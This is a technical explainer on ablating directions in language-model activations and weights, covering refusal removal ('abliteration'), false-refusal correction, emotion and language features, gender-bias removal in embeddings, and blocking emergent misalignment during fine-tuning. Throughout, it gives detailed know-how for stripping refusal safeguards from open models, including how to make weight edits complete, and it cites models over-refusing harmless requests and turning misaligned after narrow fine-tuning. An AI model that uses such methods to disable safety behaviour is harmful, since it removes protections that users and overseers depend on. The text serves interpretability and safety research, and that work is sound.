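Some models use one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute the logits, so editing the embedding also changes the logit computation. This second change has no effect if the vector being multiplied by the matrix has no component along the direction. But the final normalisation usually multiplies each entry of that vector by its own learned weight, which can restore a small component along the direction. The edited matrix then gives different logits than the original would.

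### Unedited layers

The difference between the two forms is easier to see when only some of the components that write to the residual stream are edited. The table tracks the activation's value along a direction when the embedding contributes 2 units and three layers contribute 1, 3 and 1, assuming that each layer still writes the same amount after the edit.

| Edit | After embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
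|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Activation after layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights of layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Weights of all layers, not the embedding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All writers, or activations everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the direction from the activations at one point in the model erases what earlier layers have written along it, but later layers can add it back. Editing a layer's weights stops that layer from writing along the direction but leaves whatever is already in the residual stream. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared several ways of removing refusal from ten open models and edited the attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings, so part of the direction can still enter through the token embeddings. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. The embedding of "delighted" probably carries some sentiment, while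 a property that emerges only from a whole sentence has to come from later layers.

The table's assumption that layers keep writing the same amount is also unrealistic, because each block reads a changed stream and so its output changes. Khemais derives a formula for this effect in the simplest case, where an edit to an attention head alters what the MLP block in the same layer writes. Khemais also tested 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. A simple model that ignores the effect predicted the edited network's behaviour less accurately when the effect was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The last 25 ablations did not support a clean threshold below which the simple model could be trusted, although the first 14 had suggested one.

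Later layers may also compensate for a removal, which earlier researchers named the Hydra effect. After a complete edit, these layers can't restore the component along the removed direction, but they can still produce the behaviour through another direction. If a behaviour survives, it may never have depended on the removed direction, or later layers may have compensated for the removal.

### Normalisation after the block

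The proof assumes that a block's output matrix writes straight to the stream. In several recent model families it doesn't. Young notes that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 first pass the output through an RMSNorm, which divides it by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes the same layout in Gemma 3. If $u$ is the matrix's output and $\gamma$ is the vector of gains, the stream receives a reading of

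$$\frac{(\gamma \odot \hat{r})\cdot u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Weight orthogonalisation makes $\hat{r}\cdot u$ zero, but this formula contains $\gamma \odot \hat{r}$, which usually points in a different direction.

In the toy example, the edited matrix produced (1.44, −1.08, 1). Multiplying by the normalisation gains of 2, 1 and 1 gives (2.88, −1.08, 1). Dividing this by 1.19, the root mean square of the matrix's output before the gains, leaves a sentiment reading of 0.73. The reading would have been 2.30 without the edit, so about a third of it remains. An activation edit avoids this because it acts on the residual stream after the normalisation.

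If the gains were equal, the reading would fall to 0, but the two edits would still differ because the normalisation scales up whatever the weight edit leaves. In the example, the root mean square falls from 1.91 to 1.19, so the rest of the block's output becomes 61 per cent larger. An activation edit after the normalisation leaves the rest of the output at its original size.

Normalisation before a block causes neither problem. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* shows that its gains can be folded into the matrices that read the stream, which the edit does not change.

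Ignoring normalisation after a block can cause large errors. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) breaks down what attention heads write in OLMo models and checks whether the pieces add up to the true total. Their sum was 3.05 times the true total when the normalisation was left out and 0.9999 times when it was included. In Llama 3.1, which has no normalisation at that point, the sum was 1.0008 times the true total without any correction. The experiment did not measure how much of an ablated direction returns.

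Direction-based weight edits were therefore incomplete in four of the eight larger models that Young studied. Young did not measure how much of the direction reached the residual stream in the final edited models. If one of them still refuses, the cause may be the normalisation rather than an unusually robust representation of refusal. Oblique projections, which account for the normalisation gains, are one way to make the edit complete.

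### Rounded weights

Developers often quantise a model's weights before distributing it, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. If we round each entry of the edited toy matrix to the nearest quarter, its rows become (0.75, 0.75), (−0.5, −0.5) and (1, 0), and the input (1, 1) produces a sentiment reading of 0.1. This is far below the original 2.6 but not 0, because after rounding the columns are no longer exactly perpendicular to the sentiment direction.

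If the weights are already quantised, rounding them again after the edit could undo much of it. When a direction is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each entry of its unit vector has a size of 1/64. Unless the matrix writes unusually strongly along that direction, the edit changes a typical weight by only about 1/64 of its size. Four-bit quantisation allows just 16 values, and the gaps between them are much wider than that, so rounding back to the same values would return most weights to where they started. These are rough estimates, and the exact loss depends on the rounding scheme. An activation edit doesn't depend on the weights' precision, since software normally computes activations with more digits.

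### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Every expert has its own output matrix, so a model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer has 768 of these matrices to edit instead of 24.

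The same mathematics applies to mixture-of-experts models, because ablating a weighted sum of expert outputs gives the same result as ablating each output and then summing the results with the same weights. We can therefore edit each expert separately, without knowing which ones the router will select. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi did this with GPT-OSS-20B in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using one direction for all the experts.

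If the edit missed an expert, the direction would return only on tokens routed to that expert, so a short test might not reveal the error. The router needs no edit because it doesn't write to the stream, but its selections can still change because it reads from the stream. Suppose expert A scores 2.0 on a token and expert B scores 1.8, and 0.5 of A's score comes from the removed direction. After the edit, A scores 1.5 and the router ranks B higher. Different neurons then process the token, so a small change in the stream can abruptly change the layer's output.

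Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction can stop GPT-OSS-20B from finishing its responses, though they didn't trace the failure to the router. They were studying reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and they estimated one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the first raised the share of unfinished responses from 2.4 to 39.9 per cent, with some chains of thought looping endlessly or turning into gibberish. Ablating the second raised it only to 4.1 per cent. In the three other models, which are not mixtures of experts, no edit took the share above 2.7 per cent. The experts alone don't seem to explain the failure, since ablating the second direction in the same model caused little trouble. GPT-OSS-20B was also the only one of the four explicitly trained for safety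 by reasoning about policies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

Other new designs also change which matrices need editing. Some of the Qwen models in Young's study combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute and has its own output matrix. In Qwen3.5-4B, three out of four layers use linear attention. The rule is still to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but applying it requires knowing which matrices those are.

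### Reversing, running and sharing the edit

An activation edit is usually a hook, a short function that runs each time the model reaches a chosen point. Removing the hook immediately restores the original model, except for any edited vectors still in the cache. One copy of the weights can serve edited and unedited requests at the same time, or requests with edits of different strengths.

A full weight edit can't be undone from the edited file alone, because many different matrices become the same $W'$ once they lose their component along the direction. Reversing the edit requires either the original file or the lost row for each matrix, which is (0.6, 2) for the toy matrix. Young stored each edit as an adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to untouched weights, and could therefore clear one edit before trying the next. A partial edit can be reversed by scaling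 up what remains along the direction. At strength 0.5, doubling it restores the original, apart from rounding.

The hook adds very little arithmetic. In a typical layer of a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, processing one token takes about 400 million operations, while two ablations take about 33,000, or less than 0.01 per cent. Any noticeable slowdown is more likely to come from the hook interrupting software optimised to run without stopping. Editing the weights takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating one token and adds none at run time. Nearly all the cost comes from finding and testing the direction. Arditi and colleagues estimate the total cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

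Both forms require access to the model's internals, so a user who can only send text to a company's server can make neither edit. A hook requires control over the software that runs the model and has to be installed wherever the model runs. A weight edit requires access to the weights only once. The edited file then works in ordinary software, and anyone can copy it. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the two forms interchangeably in their experiments but note that hooks correspond to a threat to a running system and weight edits to a threat to the model file.

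An edit to the weights is detectable in principle, because a complete edit makes the outputs of every matrix that writes to the residual stream perpendicular to one common direction. This would be very unlikely in an unedited model. Someone with the weights could search for such a direction without knowing which behaviour the edit was meant to remove. Rounding or a partial edit would make the pattern less exact, and a hook leaves no trace in the weights.

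## What happens to the targeted behaviour

A complete ablation mathematically guarantees that the activations have no component along the chosen direction. Claims that the behaviour is gone, or that the information behind it is gone, each require separate evidence.

A toy example shows how the three claims differ. A researcher estimates a sentiment direction from a list of emotional words and gets (1, 0, 0). Positive film reviews also contain more exclamation marks, which this stream represents on its third axis. Positive reviews average (4, 1, 2) and negative ones (0, 1, 0). Ablation changes these averages to (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0). The component is now zero, but a classifier can still tell the reviews apart by their third entry. The model will keep replying cheerfully to positive reviews if later layers also use that entry. Otherwise, the behaviour disappears but the information stays.

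### Refusal

Refusal is the best-documented example of a behaviour that ablation mostly removes. Arditi and colleagues gave each of their 13 chat models 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all. With one direction ablated, they refused far fewer and often produced harmful content. The researchers scored every reply in two ways, because either score alone can mislead. The first score is based on whether the reply contains stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish counts as compliance. The second comes from a separate model trained to recognise harmful content.

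Adding the direction had the opposite effect on 100 harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B declined, saying the information could be dangerous.

The direction also tracks refusal when nobody edits the activations. Appending certain strings of meaningless text to a harmful request stops a model from refusing. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such string lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the similarity high. This check covered only one model and one string.

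Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it stops refusal and adding it produces refusal. Both terms are easy to overinterpret.

To refuse a request, a model might have to identify the topic, classify it as harmful, select a refusal and produce an apology. Removing any one of these steps would stop the refusal. The ablation result therefore doesn't show that refusal depends on this direction alone, or that the direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name.

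In tests, Llama 2 models with the refusal direction ablated still withheld most of what harmful requests asked for when they were given their default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines. Something other than that direction could therefore still produce refusals. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen models.

Adding the vector is enough to produce refusals only because later layers already turn that signal into words of refusal. The test doesn't show whether the yoga reply came from the vector making yoga look dangerous to the model, or from the model beginning to refuse and then generating a reason. Zhao and colleagues' experiment supports the second explanation, since adding their refusal direction didn't change the models' assessment of whether a harmless request could cause harm.

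### False refusals

A developer may want to remove only the mistaken refusals. Chat models sometimes decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "how do I kill a Python process?". In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction specific to these refusals by computing the difference in means between 128 such requests that a model tended to refuse and ordinary harmless ones.

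Ablating the resulting direction in Llama 2 7B raised the share of these harmless requests that the model answered from 14.8 to 100 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2.3 to 46.1 per cent, so the direction was not specific to the harmless ones. This direction and the ordinary refusal direction both pass the test for necessity, at least in large part, which means that passing it doesn't single out one direction.

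Wang and colleagues then subtracted the part that the two directions share. If $w$ is the false-refusal vector and $\hat{v}$ the direction for refusing harmful requests, the corrected vector is

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\hat{v}\,(\hat{v}\cdot w)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for a full correction. In a toy stream, let $\hat{v}$ be (1, 0, 0) and $w$ be (0.8, 0.6, 0). An activation of (3, 1, 2) has a true-refusal reading of 3. Ablating $w$ itself gives (0.6, −0.8, 2) and cuts that reading to 0.6. The full correction turns $w$ into (0, 0.6, 0), and ablating this leaves the reading at 3.

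In Llama 2 7B, ablating the corrected direction raised compliance with the harmless requests to 65.6 per cent, while compliance with harmful ones stayed at 3.1 per cent. The correction thus preserved refusals of harmful requests, but it also meant that the model still refused about a third of the harmless ones.

Across five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, compliance with new requests from the same harmless dataset rose by 13 to 51 points. Compliance with harmful requests rose by less than 4 points on either of two test sets, and in some cases fell. Small increases can still matter when the starting rate is low. As measured by a classifier rather than phrase matching, Llama 2 7B's compliance on one of those sets rose from 1.6 to 5.4 per cent. Compliance with other harmless requests rose by 1.5 to 29 points on one outside test and changed by between −1 and +6 points on another.

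Values of $\lambda$ below 1 keep some of the overlap. At 0.5, the toy example's true-refusal reading falls from 3 to about 1.6. Wang and colleagues suggest this setting for ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off the head of a fish, which a cautious model might answer with a warning. No measurement can determine which of these refusals are false, so the developer has to decide and choose $\lambda$ accordingly.

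### Languages

Wong and colleagues ablated features for individual languages and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.69, that probability has typically halved.

The selective effect on Portuguese and German was generally larger when the researchers edited later layers. We would expect this selectivity because each non-English language's strongest feature was active on that language and nearly inactive on the others they tested, so ablating it should subtract little from those others. A feature can be inactive in an autoencoder even when the dot product is not exactly zero, so the edit may still have removed something from the other languages, but the loss figures suggest that it mattered little.

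This is good evidence that the model uses these features to predict Portuguese, but weaker evidence about whether the edited model can still write it. A model with a higher loss might answer in English or in clumsy Portuguese, and the average loss doesn't show which. Wong and colleagues tested writing only by adding directions. They asked models to translate an English sentence into an unnamed "target language" and added a vector built from one language's features. Across three models and twelve languages, this vector had the best average score of the steering methods compared, on a measure that combines correct language choice and translation quality.

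With the English features, whose removal did almost nothing at most layers, the component was zero and the behaviour carried on.

### Emotional tone

Refusal and language are unusually easy targets, because a refusal usually shows in its first few words and the features for Portuguese are few and specific. Dang and Ngo compared refusal with the emotional tone of a story, which is more diffuse, and found a limit to what an edit after the last layer can do.

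In one experiment, researchers asked models for stories whose main character was happy, sad, angry or afraid, ablated the direction for that emotion, and had another model judge which emotion each story conveyed. Three models, four emotions and three versions of the edit gave 36 combinations, with 40 stories in each. With the edit at full strength, the share of stories that conveyed the requested emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points on average. The number of emotion words fell by 17 per cent.

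This happens because an edit at this position changes only the scores of possible next tokens. Each token's score changes by a fixed amount for that token, multiplied by the cosine between the current activation and the direction. If "delighted" scores 5.0 and "pleased" 4.6, lowering the score of "delighted" by 1 makes the model write "pleased" instead, and the story is still happy.

Ablating the refusal direction has its strongest effect at the start of the reply, where one changed token can redirect everything after it. If the model opens with "Here" instead of "I cannot", the rest of the reply usually follows from that. Dang and Ngo measured how often the edit changed the model's top-ranked token, using a direction corrected for the common mode. It did so in 70 to 97 per cent of cases at the end of harmful prompts, depending on the model, but at only 5 to 15 per cent of positions within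 emotional stories. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine with the refusal direction was highest at the first generated token, at 0.27, and between 0.09 and 0.13 after that.

Raising the strength helps with tone, but slowly. The table gives averages for the corrected direction over three models and three emotions (happy, sad and afraid).

| Strength | Change in emotion words | Change in stories conveying the emotion |
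|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | −60% | −19.2 points |

At strength 3, which reverses the reading and doubles its size, most of the tone remained, even though the edit also rewrote between 53 and 62 per cent of answers to unrelated requests. With the uncorrected direction, emotion words became far more common at strength 3 because Gemma-2-9B began repeating them. Dang and Ngo prove that, for a single direction at the last layer, this trade-off between removing the behaviour and preserving other text is unavoidable. If the cosine is small wherever the behaviour occurs, only a high strength will remove the behaviour, and a high strength magnifies the effect on other text by the same factor.

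The share of stories that conveyed anger barely changed, even at strength 3. It fell from 90 to 88 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 90 to 85 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, and stayed at 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen model, angry words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per hundred as the anger moved into the narration.

Some refusals came after the first few tokens of a reply. Gemma-2-9B, edited with the corrected direction, stopped opening with a refusal. In 116 of 240 replies, however, it still declined by deflecting the request in later sentences, for example by explaining why it was harmful, which a count of opening phrases would have missed.

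This doesn't show that ablation can't remove tone. Dang and Ngo edited only the last position in the network, after the earlier layers had already computed a plan for a sad story with the sad component intact. Their prompts also asked for the emotion by name, which makes it hard to suppress. An edit at every layer might do better. Tigges and colleagues made such an edit and it badly damaged the classification of film reviews, but that task tests recognising sentiment, not writing with it.

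### What remains readable

Word embeddings provided the first clear evidence that removing a component does not necessarily remove the information. Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected the gender direction out of neutral words such as "nurse" and made those words equally close to both members of each of dozens of gendered pairs. By their own measure, this removed the bias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether the bias could still be recovered.

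A clustering algorithm, given no labels, sorted the edited vectors of 1,000 words into two groups. The words were the 500 that had leaned most strongly towards each gender before the edit. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the unedited vectors. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested on 4,000 others was 88.88 per cent accurate after the edit, down from 98.25 per cent before it.

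Stereotyped words stay near each other because they share much more than their gender component. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For two word vectors $a$ and $b$, ablation changes the dot product to

$$a'\cdot b' = a\cdot b - (\hat{r}\cdot a)(\hat{r}\cdot b)$$

If both vectors have length 1 and their components along the gender direction are 0.2 and 0.3, removing that direction lowers their dot product by only 0.06. A cosine similarity of 0.6 falls to about 0.58 rather than 0.54, because the removal also shortens the vectors slightly.

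The choice of direction probably made matters worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues derived theirs from pairs such as "she" and "he", so removing it did not necessarily give female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped words the same average. The averages almost certainly still differed, because the clustering algorithm divides the space with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does. Removing a direction computed from the stereotyped words themselves would have made the averages equal and so, by the *LEACE* result, prevented linear classifiers from detecting the lean. Non-linear classifiers, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg trained, might still have detected it.

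Results were similar for a method that separates out gender during training by pushing it into the last entry of each word vector, which users can discard. Clustering on the remaining entries still recovered the words' gender lean 85.6 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the remaining information is the part most likely to cause harm. A program that screens job applications can learn to mark down words that cluster with "receptionist", even if it never compares anything with the word "she". *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) addressed this kind of problem by defining the target more broadly. Its method reduces a word's similarity to inappropriate neighbours as well as its gender component.

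A word embedding has no behaviour of its own, so the information left in it after ablation matters only if another program uses it. In a language model, the later layers use what is left. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 that are so close to perpendicular that ablating one leaves more than 99 per cent of the other's length. Ablating the refusal direction may therefore remove most of the model's refusals while leaving most of its information about whether a request is harmful.

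### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

All the edits so far change a finished model, but a developer can also ablate a direction during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn its new task without it. Researchers have tried this against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

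In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same replies twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompts described the speaker. Nadaf kept several directions, which together form a subspace, and ablated them all at once.

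Without the edit, 27.7 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf projected the subspace out throughout fine-tuning, none were. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. But the edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving the bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score and the main result are not independent, because both come from the same judge's alignment ratings. Still, the edit may have prevented the model from learning to act as a reckless adviser at all, rather than separating the narrow lesson from its wider effects.

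The timing of the ablation made a large difference. Ablating the same subspace in an already fine-tuned model removed only about 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent confidence interval: 17 to 52 per cent). Nadaf's data don't show whether the rest came through other directions or the edit was less effective at that stage.

Nadaf also tried keeping the subspace in the activations but stopping the weight updates from writing along it. This barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6 per cent with the constraint and 26.7 without it. A likely reason is that the original model could already write along the subspace, so fine-tuning only had to make more use of that ability.

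Editing the weights after fine-tuning also failed. Nadaf removed the subspace from matrices that write to the residual stream, then searched for persona directions again in the edited model. About 97 per cent of what the search found lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. The edit presumably left some layers or matrices able to write along the subspace, since this result would be impossible if every write were perpendicular to it. The component along the subspace was therefore not zero, which only the second search revealed. Nadaf also added increasing amounts of the persona signal and found that misalignment began at the same dose as in the unedited model, whereas a real removal should have raised that dose.

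Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction during fine-tuning is riskier than projecting it out. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. The proposed explanation is that subtraction pushes the reading along the direction below zero, and training compensates by pushing it back up. Projection always sets the reading to zero, so compensating would have no effect. The experiment used one training run per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

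A milder approach is to penalise harmful changes in a feature instead of removing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. During fine-tuning, they compared each feature's activation with its value in a frozen copy of the original model and added a penalty if it had moved in the harmful direction. For example, if a harmful feature has an activation of 0.5 in the original model and fine-tuning raises it to 0.8, the penalty is the square of the increase, 0.09. If fine-tuning leaves it at 0.5 or lowers it to 0.2, there is no penalty, so the model can still use the feature as much as it did before.

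At one strength, this penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93 per cent, averaged over six kinds of bad data. The model's performance on the narrow task fell by only 4 per cent, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points. The penalty therefore preserved most of what the model learned about the narrow task while preventing most of the broader misalignment, which Nadaf's projection did not do. The experiments used different models, data and features, so we can't tell whether the results differ because the penalty is gentler.

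The protection weakened with prolonged fine-tuning, and misalignment returned even though the penalty was still being applied. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started relying on other features or layers with a similar function. This risk is specific to edits made during training, because further training on bad advice can strengthen new alternatives, while a finished model can only use those it already has.

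## Why other behaviour changes too

Ablation removes the direction whatever text the model is processing, so its side effects depend on what else the model uses that direction for and on how removing it affects the rest of the network.

### Features that overlap with the removed direction

Suppose a model represents politeness along (1, 0, 0), and a researcher removes the toy sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.6, so ablation turns the politeness vector into (1, 0, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0), which has length 0.8. In general, a feature whose cosine with the removed direction is ρ keeps a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of its length.

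The loss is larger for a later block that detects politeness by taking the dot product with (1, 0, 0). That dot product is now 0.64, because ablation reduces the component along the feature's own direction to 1 − ρ².

| Cosine with removed direction | Length left | Reading left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% |
| 1 or −1 | 0% | 0% |

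The edit can also create a signal where there was none. Polite text had a value of 0 on the second axis before the edit and has −0.48 after it. If the model uses that axis for formality, later layers will process polite text as if it were informal. The size of this false signal is the product of the two features' cosines with the removed direction, here 0.6 × 0.8.

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so removing one shortens the other by about 0.01 per cent. We should therefore expect overlap to damage a few related features badly and most others hardly at all. These changes in length follow from the geometry, but we can't work out from them how much behaviour will change. A feature at 80 per cent of its length may still be strong enough to have its usual effect, or it may fall just below the level at which a neuron responds.

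### Two features on one axis

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured this damage in networks small enough to trace every feature. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it, to fit 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature was present in a tenth of the inputs. They placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions, so removing B's direction also removed A's.

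Across 30 of these networks, the edit raised the mean squared error in rebuilding A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. That is worse than always outputting zero for A, which would give an error of about 0.041. The average error over all 15 features other than B rose only from 0.0228 to 0.0276, so the average alone does not show how badly the edit damaged A.

If the two directions are not exactly aligned, a different linear edit can delete B and leave A untouched. Samanta and colleagues prove that any such edit must stretch some other vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 when the cosine ρ is 0.6 and about 7 when it is 0.99. In the toy stream, an edit that keeps politeness and deletes sentiment must stretch (0.8, −0.6, 0) to (1.25, 0, 0).

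Training can suppress a feature without this side effect. Samanta and colleagues froze the four-dimensional representation and trained the networks to stop reporting B. The error on A stayed exactly the same, because training changed only B's output. It pushed B's score below zero, and the output unit turns negative numbers into zero. The signal for B was still in the representation. In 100 networks, restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B.

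The researchers then let the representation change too and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, even though the training objective did not include B's output. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its vector kept its full length. B had been disturbing the other predictions, and training reduced the disturbance. Ablating a finished model involves no further training, so the other features cannot adapt in this way.

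In another 1,200 runs, Samanta and colleagues let the networks learn the arrangement themselves. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 per cent of runs when they occurred independently and in 48 per cent when they seldom occurred together. If language models arrange features similarly, overlap may mostly affect features that rarely appear alongside the target behaviour. Tests on texts showing that behaviour would miss those effects. The researchers used synthetic inputs and make no such claim about language models.

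### What all texts have in common

The component that activations share, called the common mode, can overlap substantially with the removed direction even if no single feature does. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, objected that ablation treats zero as the value for an absent behaviour, although typical activations lie far from the origin. They found that ablation made one recurrent model produce nonsense.

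Suppose every activation in the toy stream contains a component of about (0, 0, 10), and the two sets of prompts contain slightly different amounts of it. The difference in means then includes part of the third axis and gives, say, the direction (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). A neutral text at (0, 0, 10) has a reading of 4.8 along this direction. Ablation moves the text to (−2.88, −3.07, 7.70), which gives it large negative values on both sentiment axes.

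Dang and Ngo measure this problem with the overlap

$$\omega = |\hat{r}\cdot\hat{\mu}|$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the unit vector along the average activation on ordinary prompts, with each activation first scaled to a standard size. In the toy example the overlap is 0.48. For refusal directions at the last layer, it was between 0.02 and 0.13 in four Qwen models and between 0.32 and 0.47 in two Llama and two Gemma models.

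The share of an activation that ablation removes depends on the cosine between the activation and the direction. Dang and Ngo prove that the average cosine on ordinary prompts is proportional to the overlap, and close to it if the activations cluster tightly. In Gemma-2-9B, where the overlap was 0.47, the cosine averaged 0.68 on harmful prompts and 0.44 on ordinary ones. The share removed on ordinary prompts was therefore about two-thirds of the share removed on harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the overlap was 0.04, the averages were 0.53 and −0.02, so ablation barely changed the activations on ordinary prompts.

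The same pattern appears with emotions. Dang and Ngo calculated how often removing an emotion's direction would change the most likely next token in stories about that emotion and in stories about three others. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Emotion removed | Overlap | Tokens changed in its own stories | Tokens changed in other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 0.004 | 7.0% | 4.9% |
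| Sad | 0.060 | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Happy | 0.121 | 11.9% | 17.4% |
| Angry | 0.134 | 27.1% | 21.7% |

Removing the happiness direction changed more words in sad, angry and frightened stories than in happy ones. In the other seven models, damage to other stories also tended to rise with the overlap.

Principal component analysis subtracts the average, so it misses the common mode. Dang and Ngo checked three models and found that the common mode had a cosine of only 0.11 to 0.22 with the main axis of variation.

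### An exact formula at the last layer

After the last block, the model only normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. This lets Dang and Ngo derive an exact formula for the effect of an edit at this point.

Let $d$ be the number of dimensions, and let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's gains. RMSNorm divides an activation $x$ by its root mean square, which is its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The logits are therefore

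$$\ell(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\,W_U G\,x$$

The edit replaces $x$ with $x' = x - s(\hat{r}\cdot x)\hat{r}$. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so the edit subtracts $s(\hat{r}\cdot x)$ times the fixed vector $f = W_U G\,\hat{r}$ from $W_U G\,x$. This vector has one number for every token in the vocabulary and doesn't depend on the text. If $\kappa$ is the cosine between $x$ and $\hat{r}$, then $\hat{r}\cdot x = \kappa\lVert x\rVert$, and the length cancels:

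$$\ell(x') = \tau\left[\ell(x) - s\sqrt{d}\,\kappa\,f\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s(2-s)\kappa^2}}$$

The factor $\tau$ appears because the edited activation has a different length. It is positive and multiplies every logit, so it can't change which token has the highest logit.

As an example, suppose the activation is (3, 1, 2), the sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), ablation is at full strength and the gains are 1. The cosine between the activation and the direction is 0.69. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 1, 0) for "delightful", (0.5, 0, 1) for "fine" and (−1, −1, 0) for "terrible".

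| Token | Original logit | Bias | Sum | After rescaling by 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | 1.85 | −1.68 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| fine | 1.62 | −0.36 | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| terrible | −1.85 | +1.68 | −0.17 | −0.23 |

The model would have written "delightful" and now writes "fine".

The edit thus changes the scores of the same words on every text, and only the size and sign of the change vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine with the refusal direction averaged 0.43 on harmful prompts and −0.21 on ordinary ones. The edit lowers the scores of "I" and "cannot" on harmful prompts, so by the formula it must raise them on the average ordinary prompt, by about half as much.

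The proof ignores a tiny constant in the normalisation, and its claim about the chosen token assumes that the model always picks the one with the highest logit. To test the result, Dang and Ngo predicted the first token of each reply from stored activations and compared it with what the running model wrote. The predictions matched 96.1 per cent of the time overall but only 82.1 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Dang and Ngo link the shortfall to refusals that return later in the reply, but those can't explain a mismatch in the first token.

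The identity holds only at the last layer. After an earlier edit, attention and neurons process the altered stream before it reaches the logits, and no comparably simple formula exists. Arditi and colleagues edited every layer, so the figures here don't apply to their models.

### When the text collapses

The bias competes with the differences between the model's own logits. If those differences are much larger than the bias, most of the model's preferences survive. If the bias is larger, the same few tokens can win at every step whatever the context, and the text turns into repetition. Dang and Ngo compare the two in a collapse index,

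$$\beta = \frac{s\sqrt{d}\,|\kappa|\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the vector $f$ across the vocabulary and $\sigma_\ell$ that of the original logits. For the three-token example above, the index is 0.82.

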